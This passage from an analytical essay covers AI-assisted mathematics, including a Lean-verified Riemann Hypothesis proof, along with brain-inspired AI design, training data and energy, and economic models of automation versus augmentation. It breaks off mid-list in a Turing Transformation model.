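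He could do so because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It ran to 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well before there was a proof to fit it to.
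- The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check.

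Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Claude relied on human work. It learned from human text, a human mathematician guided it, and its argument descends from one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. The Lean code also uses many published results. But no text contained the proof, so predicting what mathematicians had already written could not have been enough. Nobody has repeated the work with a model that lacked either the human text or the later practice, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

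### Solving a problem and understanding it

Whether a machine has outperformed people also depends on what one counts. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another great open problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

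The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. According to their declaration, as quoted in a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), problem-solving is only a tool and a proxy for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which others then simplified until students could learn it. If machines produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can absorb them, those verdicts may no longer indicate new understanding.

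Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that understanding is what matters but expected the objection to become less convincing over time. He pointed out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as interpreting human work sometimes does.

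The Riemann proof came two months later and supports both sides in part. The checkers established that it was correct in about a day, but explaining it is taking longer. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. However, people and Claude shortened the formal proof more than two-hundredfold within five days, so AI may speed up the explaining too. Lean only checks whether a proof is correct, so practising against it gives a system no incentive to write clear proofs unless people ask for clarity separately.

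### When human examples help

Human examples help most when a task is broad and has no clear score. There is no rule for deciding whether a letter of condolence is good, so a program can't learn to write one by producing a million and scoring the results automatically. Human writing shows what such letters are like, and people's reactions are the standard for judging them. Examples also provide a starting point for tasks where random trial and error would almost never succeed, such as proving interesting theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

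Training a system only to match human examples limits its performance when results can be scored clearly and each attempt takes little time or money. Go meets both conditions, and formal mathematics increasingly does too. AlphaFold's problem had clear answers but expensive experiments, so it needed a large stock of past measurements. In most jobs, whether human examples limit performance will vary from task to task. For example, a program can test in seconds whether code runs, but it may take years to learn whether the customer was right to want it.

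This also helps explain why some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Brynjolfsson quotes the robotics developer Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level in intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Brynjolfsson goes further and argues that it is often easier to build a machine that is superhuman at something new than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks. People have evolved over millions of years to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry, so how easy these tasks feel to us is a poor guide to how hard they are to automate.

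As of December 2026, the Riemann proof shows that the first half of Moravec's observation is an understatement. The second half is now only partly true. Machines recognise objects well, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and legged robots can cross rough ground. Many of those robots learned to walk in simulators, where a fall does no damage and the program can try again at once. Handling unfamiliar objects in homes is still much harder. Simulators reproduce soft or slippery things poorly, practice with real objects is slow and causes breakages, and the internet has almost no data on how things feel to the touch, such as a wet plate during washing up. Robotics companies have therefore gone back to the method AlphaGo started with, and pay people to guide robots through household chores so that the machines can copy them.

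## Does modelling AI on the brain produce better machines?

Developers can model AI on the brain even if they don't use human examples. Neural networks began as models of the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple switches that add up their inputs, and the units in today's networks descend from theirs. This kind of likeness concerns only a machine's inner workings.

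### What engineers took from biology

Machine vision is the clearest example of AI borrowing from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, called complex, responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

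The result was the convolutional network. It passes a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the whole picture, so it can detect the same feature anywhere. It then pools the responses in each neighbourhood, which makes small shifts in the picture matter less. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, traces pooling to the complex cells.

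Sharing one filter across the picture greatly reduces the number of weights. Connecting every pixel of a 200-by-200 picture to each of 40,000 units in the next layer would take 1.6 billion weights, while a three-by-three filter has nine. But the cortex has no known way of copying one cell's connections to all the others, so the sharing was an engineering addition. The training method, backpropagation, was another. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

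Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology than to neuroscience. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, the gap between the reward they expected and the one they got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this in the 1980s to expectations that change from moment to moment. Their method calculates an error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

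Here *V*(*s*) is the reward the system predicts from its present situation, *r* is the reward that arrives, and *V*(*s*′) is the reward it predicts from the next situation. The factor *γ*, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If *δ* is positive, things went better than predicted and the system raises *V*(*s*); if *δ* is negative, the system lowers *V*(*s*).

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine cells, which release a chemical involved in motivation and learning. An unexpected drop of juice made the cells fire faster. Once a monkey had learned that juice followed a signal, the cells responded to the signal instead, and if the juice didn't come, they fired less at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that *δ* behaves in the same way. Engineers got the algorithm from theories of animal behaviour, not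 from dopamine, and neuroscientists later used it to explain the cells.

Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind nearly all leading language models, has a weak link to biology. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. For example, the network can give "soup" a large proportion when processing "it" in "Anna left the soup because it was cold".

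Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced this kind of attention in 2014 to solve a problem in machine translation, where programs had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Fellous and colleagues call the transformer's version "rather abstract", but compare it to how surrounding context changes a cortical cell's response. This resemblance doesn't show that the idea was borrowed from the brain. Human attention picks out a few things and neglects the rest, whereas a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one.

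In a statement printed with the workshop report, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes the history of AI as one of borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting", and translating them into algorithms. His examples are neural networks, convolution and reinforcement learning; he doesn't mention transformers.

### The case for borrowing more

NeuroAI is AI research that takes ideas from neuroscience. Its supporters point to what brains do well and current systems do badly or inefficiently. Fellous and colleagues write most about using little energy, learning from few examples, learning throughout life, and controlling a body.

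Ordinary computers waste energy moving numbers between memory and the processor. Brains store and process information in the same tissue, and their cells send a pulse only when there is something to send. Neuromorphic engineers build chips on these principles.

Language models also stop learning when their training ends, because using a model doesn't change its weights. Further training on new material tends to damage what the model learned before, whereas a person can learn a new colleague's name without forgetting the old ones. Fellous and colleagues suggest giving networks some connections that change quickly and others that change slowly, with a signal like the brain's chemical ones to control when learning happens. Developers currently work around this by letting a model save notes and read them later, which helps it remember a fact but probably does less for a skill.

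The report's best example of bodily control is the reflex that keeps your eyes steady when you turn your head. New glasses change how far the eyes need to move, so the world blurs at first. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, detects the blur and slowly corrects the reflex. The corrected reflex is as fast as before, and someone used to seeing both with and without the glasses can switch at once. Robots also have layers of fast and slow control, but engineers usually design these layers by hand and fix them in advance. Animals also have springy tendons and soft tissue, which leave less for the brain to calculate.

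These describe well what machines lack, but they don't show that copying the brain is the way to supply it. The workshop's own list of the field's weaknesses includes too few "success stories", or too few visible ones. Fellous and colleagues also warn against copying a brain structure without a specific hypothesis about why it helps.

### How much text and power each side uses

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the rate assumed in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), this is about 25 trillion words, or 300,000 to a million times the child's total. The thousand- to ten-thousand-fold gap mentioned earlier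 fits models trained on up to about a trillion words.

The comparison is rough and in some ways unfair. Children learn from sight, touch and other people's replies as well as from words, and the model learns far more law and chemistry than any twelve-year-old knows.

A better test is to give a machine about as many words as a child hears. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. He compared them with parents' reports of which words 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, could say. He modelled the odds that a child says a particular word as proportional to *t*^*κ*, where *t* is the child's age. If *κ* is 1, each hour of listening counts as much as the last, and doubling the age doubles the odds. Across five groups of children, *κ* was between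 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds more than a thousandfold. For the language models, *κ* stayed around 1.

Children may speed up because their memory and processing mature, or because the words they know help them work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate these explanations, so the result shows that much faster learning is possible but not what an engineer should copy to achieve it. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard and found that the shortfall is uneven. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but on meaning and world knowledge they gained less than models trained on synthetic text.

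Training AI also takes far more power than running a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest training run draws over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which is enough to run five million brains. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, and the training run uses that much in two minutes.

However, developers train a model once and millions of people can then use it. *AI energy use*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, puts the energy used by a chatbot query below what a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. In that time, a 1,000-watt oven uses enough energy to run a brain for about eight minutes. If the answer saves somebody an hour's thought, the machine may well have used less energy than the brain would have, leaving aside the query's share of the training. Long tasks that run for hours use far more.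 The brain's advantage is therefore clearest in learning, and in devices such as robots that have to carry their own power supply.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program only by adding knowledge, which works for a while. But much more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Programs that rely on search and learning benefit most from it, and the added knowledge often gets in the way.

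His examples come from four fields. In chess, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers discarded hand-made detectors for edges and shapes once deep networks could learn their own.

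These cases are strong evidence against programming a machine with its designers' ideas about how they think, but weaker evidence against copying the brain, because introspection reveals little about how the brain works. A chess player can describe a plan but not the wiring of the visual cortex. Sutton grants that modern vision systems kept convolution. His own field, reinforcement learning, came from the study of animals. He even wants machines that "can discover like we can", which is a very general kind of human likeness.

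He also chose his cases and left out projects where more computation achieved little. The chess machine relied partly on human knowledge, since grandmasters helped its engineers tune how it evaluated positions. More importantly, the lesson doesn't help anyone choose which learning system to scale up. Two networks may both improve with more computation, even if one needs only a tenth as much data as the other.

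In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers to recognise pictures without convolution's built-in filters. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The structure that convolution borrows from the brain made up for a shortage of data and became less useful when data was plentiful. If that holds more widely, ideas from the brain should help most where examples are scarce, as in robotics, and least where they are plentiful, as with text.

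Today's leading language models mostly support Sutton. Developers are investing heavily in computation. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the current holder at about 1,037 megawatts. Design still matters. When handling a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's larger V4 model needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, mainly because it compresses what it stores about earlier text and skips parts of it. The model also uses just 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. Brains also save energy by leaving most cells quiet, but DeepSeek justifies its choices by cost and performance, and the underlying design is still a transformer.

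### Brain-inspired designs against ordinary ones

A fair test would compare a brain-inspired design with a standard one given the same resources. Few such tests exist, and the results of the best-known recent one were unfavourable to the brain-inspired part.

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Its designers took from neuroscience the idea that slow processes in the brain guide fast ones, and built a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that HRM, with only 27 million weights and about a thousand training examples, could solve hard Sudokus and mazes. It also scored 41% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

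ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested which parts of the system contributed to its performance in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which was impressive for its size. But when the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead. Most of the benefit came from feeding the system's answer back in for another attempt, and one round of this added 13 points.

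Two later results are consistent with this. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that an eight-layer worker alone did about as well as a four-layer planner and a four-layer worker together. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million weights, scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

The brain can still be given some credit, because the cortex also reuses the same cells over time, while most artificial networks add more layers. Fellous and colleagues criticise artificial networks for this difference. However, the Universal Transformer had a similar loop in 2018, and HRM's distinguishing feature was its hierarchy.

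Even the transformer comparison matched the models only on size. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of networks that reuse their layers, distinguishes between matching models on number of weights, on computation in training and on computation in use. A design that does better under one of these comparisons can do worse under another. In one case the survey describes, a standard model used as much computation when run as a looped model making three passes, but the looped model had been trained with four.

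A more favourable result comes from psychology. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested transformers whose memory of earlier words fades, as people's does. The models were trained on 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. Fading memory improved their language learning but made them worse at predicting how long people take to read. This human limitation helped models with little data, much as convolution did, but nobody has shown that it would help a model trained on trillions of words.

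Claims about energy are harder to judge. SpikingBrain 1.0, a Chinese family of language models, uses pulses modelled on those of nerve cells. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes its successor, estimates that the earlier 7-billion-weight model cut energy use more than fortyfold compared with standard arithmetic. That figure is theoretical rather than measured, and it doesn't compare two finished systems doing the same work equally well.

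Supporters of NeuroAI reasonably complain that such contests usually take place on graphics chips, which suit the large, regular calculations of a transformer but handle sparse, irregular ones badly. The engineer Jason Eshraghian argues in the workshop report that good ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't fit this hardware. He may be right, but a buyer has to pay for the hardware too, and a design that needs its own chips has to beat ordinary chips, which the industry improves every year.

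Tobi Delbruck, who has spent decades building electronics modelled on the nervous system, wrote for the same report that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital chips kept improving. He still expects sparse computing to spread through phones, wearable devices and robots, but in small steps, each funded by profits from the one before.

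## Is it worth more to automate existing work or to add new abilities?

Employers pay for abilities, and a machine can do a clerk's job without being structured like a brain. The economic case for human-like AI therefore rests on matching what people can do. Brynjolfsson accepts that matching human abilities would be valuable, but argues that machines with new abilities would be worth far more.

### Brynjolfsson's argument

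Automation and augmentation both raise labour productivity, so the disagreement is about which kind of gain is larger in the long run.

Brynjolfsson imagines that, 3,500 years ago, Daedalus, the legendary Greek craftsman whose statues could walk and talk, has a team of engineers. They build machines that do all the work of their fellow Greeks: herding sheep, making clay pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. Labour productivity soars and everyone can live at leisure. But the Greeks are still far poorer and less healthy than we are, because unlimited free pots are not worth very much and bloodletting doesn't cure disease.

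Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have created since ancient times comes from goods and services that not even ancient kings had, rather than from cheaper versions of old ones. The same goes for individual businesses. Jeff Bezos might have cut costs a little if he had put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find, judge and buy books.

Brynjolfsson adds that people and machines together can do many more tasks than people can do alone, such as seeing X-rays or etching millions of transistors on a piece of silicon. This is almost true by definition, since the larger set of tasks contains the smaller one. But the number of tasks doesn't determine their value, and cheaper bread may be worth more than many new abilities that nobody wants. The argument therefore depends mostly on the history.

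That history includes the claim that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which comes from an early version of *New Frontiers*, a study by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024). The study measured new job titles rather than new occupations. It compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The bureau doesn't count the people under each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed, for example, that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. Many of the titles are also new names for specialised versions of old work. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began choosing and serving wine in restaurants. "Solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018, is closer to what Brynjolfsson has in mind.

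The same study has better evidence for the argument. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced. A 1976 machine for processing mail counted as automation, and a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation. A patent could be both. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, while automation didn't predict them. This was a demanding test, because both kinds of patent tended to affect the same occupations. The result shows that improving what workers can offer leads to new kinds of work, though it doesn't show how much the new goods are worth.

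### How much past growth came from automation

Brynjolfsson also says that augmentation has been far more important than automation for most of the past two centuries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, come close to the opposite conclusion for the United States since 1950. They divide production into tasks that have existed throughout, such as tilling soil, and ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. By their main estimate, private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs, including machines as well as labour.)

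Automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper than the worker. The larger gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. So Daedalus's machines might have been worth more after a century than when he first switched them on.

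The 87% is a rough figure, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Under a different assumption about how tasks combine, the minimum falls to 57%. Their categories also differ from Brynjolfsson's. They count a tractor as automating the tilling of soil, though it also lets a farmer work at a scale that was impossible before. They put new products in a residual category, which official statistics measure badly. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note that GDP misses free digital goods and some improvements in quality. The price of antibiotics, for example, doesn't measure what they are worth to someone with pneumonia. So even if automation accounts for most measured growth, new goods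 may account for much of the improvement in people's lives.

### Why the last tasks matter most

A simple model shows why automating nearly all existing work can be worthwhile. Suppose a workshop spends ten hours on each table: five on sawing, four on sanding and assembly, and one on varnishing. Nobody will buy a table with a step missing. If a machine saws for free and the sawyers move to the other jobs, each table takes five hours of labour, so the same staff make twice as many. If machines take over sanding and assembly too, each table takes one hour, and the staff make ten times as many as at first.

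In general, suppose that every unit of output needs all tasks in fixed proportion, and that workers whose tasks become free move to the tasks that remain. If a share *s* of the work becomes free, each unit needs only 1 − *s* as much labour as before, so output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)

This is 2 when *s* is 50% and 10 when *s* is 90%. It has no limit as *s* approaches 1.

Most of the gain from automating existing work comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of the work doubles output. Going from 90% to 99% covers less than a tenth of the original work but multiplies output by ten. By contrast, improving a tool for a task that already takes no labor may add nothing. If a workshop has automated sawing but still varnishes by hand, a saw that runs a thousand times faster doesn't raise output, because varnishing still limits it.

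This is a good economic argument for human-like AI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Such a machine could do every task that people now do for a living, so no task left to humans would slow down the rest of the work, whereas a superhuman specialist would leave many. However, the argument supports only a broad range of abilities, and a machine could have that without behaving like a person, learning from people or working like a brain. It needn't even be one machine, since several very different specialists could cover the ten hours between them.

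The model also weakens another piece of Brynjolfsson's evidence, the more than tenfold growth in wages since 1820. In the workshop, automation alone makes an hour of human labour produce two or ten times as many tables. Rising average wages are therefore compatible with either kind of technology, though the average does not show which workers gain.

### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on whether workers can move to other tasks. If the sawyers can't learn to varnish, the workshop makes no more tables than before, however cheap sawing becomes.

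It also depends on fixed proportions. In a whole economy, people can often make do with less of one thing if another becomes cheap. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as substitution gets easier. Jones and Tonetti show that if a share *s* of the economy, measured by cost, becomes free and everyone else stays where they are, output rises by a factor of

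(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

If the freed workers do move, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − *σ*), which gives the workshop's formula when *σ* is 0. The table shows how much output multiplies in each case. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of *σ*.

| Share of work that becomes free | Fixed proportions, nobody moves | Fixed proportions, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, nobody moves | *σ* = 0.3, workers move |
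|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 |

The gains can be small if workers don't move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of all the work people could do at a computer, at no cost. They estimate that this work makes up about a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and making all of it free would add less than 2%.

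If *σ* were 1 or more, making a single task free would be enough for unlimited output. History suggests *σ* is lower. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculations to do. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. This is good evidence about machines that need a person to direct them, but weaker evidence about machines that can also choose which calculations to do.

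Two more assumptions matter as *s* approaches 1. The model treats every task as essential and labour as the only scarce input, whereas a real workshop would run out of wood. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter of the NBER volume, separates "bottleneck" work, which growth can't continue without, from "supplementary" work. Restrepo expects growing computing power to automate all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work without slowing growth. If that is right, machines need only the abilities that bottleneck work requires, not the whole human range.

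Finally, the workshop makes only tables, and a household with ten tables isn't ten times better off than a household with one. The Greeks had the same problem with their pots. The model explains how much an economy can produce of what it already makes, but not what else it could make, which is the subject of Brynjolfsson's argument.

### Could Daedalus's machines have invented something better?

Daedalus's engineers automated a list of jobs. A machine with all human abilities could do more than those jobs, because people also invent things. The Greeks of 3,500 years ago presumably had much the same natural abilities as we do, and over the following centuries people with those abilities progressed from bloodletting to antibiotics. Machines that could experiment, argue and teach as well as the Greeks, in greater numbers and without sleep, might have developed antibiotics sooner. The thought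 experiment therefore shows the limits of automating particular tasks, but not of AI with the full range of human abilities.

The best reply is that such a machine would create most of its value by giving people new abilities, as Brynjolfsson recommends. Antibiotics are valuable because they cure infections, not because they save the labour of bloodletters. Discoverers also relied on instruments that do what no person can, such as microscopes, and a human-like inventor would need those too. If invention is what matters, developers can aim at it directly. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures without having the full range of human skills.

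This reply supports Brynjolfsson's view that new goods are worth more than cheaper old ones, but it doesn't show that human-like AI is a poor way to get them. AlphaFold does one step in biological research, and researchers still have to do the others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also in the NBER volume, models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. In this model, how much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

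The workshop's formula also applies in this model. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportion, applying unlimited intelligence to half of them and spending the money saved on the other half only doubles the rate of progress compared with research done entirely by people. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trial would still take years. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek conclude that covering many tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few. They name physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt new things as limits.

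A broad range of abilities therefore matters for inventing new goods as well as for producing old ones. But research also needs some abilities that humans don't have. If an experiment is slow because cells take days to grow, an AI that matches a laboratory technician won't shorten it, but a good enough simulation of the cells might.

### Why economists' growth forecasts differ so much

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gives one of the lowest forecasts. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving in cost. AI affects about 5% of the work within ten years and makes it about 14% cheaper, for a gain of about 0.7%. The working-paper version estimates that total factor productivity would rise by at most 0.66% over the decade. GDP would rise by more, because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics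 of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, predicted a 7% gain for the world economy, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

These results are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. Acemoglu's figures also date from 2024, and AI can do much more now than it could then.

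Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on science, which is more important. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, see this as the main difference between Acemoglu and Charles Jones, who had used growth of 10% a year in a thought experiment about the risks of AI. Making existing work cheaper raises output once, whereas faster discovery can raise it repeatedly, because each discovery may help to fund or produce the next. Acemoglu justified the omission by saying that such large advances were unlikely within ten years. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that harder to believe, although a proof adds nothing to GDP until someone finds a use for it.

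A model can include research and still forecast modest growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI gradually automates research as well as production. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to better machines and further automation. But if machines keep improving relative to people at the average rate for American business, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

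Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The machines' lead over people at each task then grows by 9.5% a year instead of 3.6%. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result is best read as a sign that growth would be too fast for the model to describe. The scenario is deliberately extreme and starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate.

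In the model, *Φ* measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth through research and investment. Growth keeps accelerating if *Φ* is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. *Φ* is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one, so fairly small changes in the assumptions could push the slow scenario above 1. Even then, growth would take a long time to speed up, because the tasks that people do would hold it back.

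Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In Trammell and Korinek's review, by contrast, automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, raises growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not.

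| Forecast | Does AI speed up research? | How far automation goes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Left out | About 5% of work in ten years | At most 0.66% more productivity over ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Yes | Spreads at its historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Yes | Spreads at the computer industry's pace | Growth without limit before 2060, if no task always needs people |
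| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | All software research, 5% of other sectors | Growth without limit within six years |

Acemoglu's forecast is low partly because it leaves out research. Among the forecasts that include research, the crucial assumption is how quickly machines take over the tasks that would otherwise hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios show this because they use the same value of *σ* and the same equation for producing ideas, and the only real difference is how fast the machines improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

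Jones and Tonetti think that for decades people will probably keep doing work such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. This work relies on perception, movement and care for others, which Moravec and Brynjolfsson thought would be hardest for machines. The forecasts of the fastest growth depend on machines matching people in these abilities, which come most easily to us, unless growth can continue without automating such work, as Restrepo suggests it might.

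## Does copying a human skill have to replace the worker who has it?

Machines with the full range of human abilities could make an economy much richer without making most workers better off. Brynjolfsson calls this danger the "Turing Trap". But copying a single skill often helps workers who lack it, so the danger doesn't depend only on how closely a machine resembles a person.

### The Turing Trap

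Brynjolfsson argues that workers who know something a firm needs can ask for more pay and a say in decisions, because they can leave and take the knowledge with them. No one person can know everything that even a medium-sized business needs, so many people share this power. Once the knowledge is in software, he says, a firm can own it, copy it and sell it. Workers then depend on whoever controls the machines, and people with economic power tend to gain political power too.

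The "trap" is that the people who lose out may be unable to reverse this. A fully automated country could in principle give everyone a share of its output. But people whose work nobody needs would be in a weak position if those in control later decided to stop sharing it. Brynjolfsson describes an equilibrium in which "those without power have no way to improve their outcomes".

The claim that workers can't get their power back is more speculative than the claim that they could lose it. Brynjolfsson's main precedent is free trade. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners broke the bargain as they gained power. But he also says the backlash led to tariffs, so the losers still had enough political power to change policy. Gonçalves objects that the idea of a trap hides the possibility of democratic control over technology. Brynjolfsson does call for stronger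 political institutions, but he fears that concentrated wealth would weaken them first.

### A model in which most workers gain

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating a rare skill can help most workers. In their model, making one unit of a product takes an hour of a skilled task and an hour of a common task. All workers have two hours and are equally good at the common task. Workers without the skill are so slow at the skilled task that no firm hires them, and they work for themselves.

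The result depends on four quantities:

- *w* is what anyone can earn per hour by working for themselves. Suppose it is 0.3 units of the product.
- *b* is the share of output lost when one person no longer does both tasks, for example because people have to coordinate. Suppose it is 0.4.
- *c* is the cost of having AI do the skilled task for one unit. Suppose it is 0.3.
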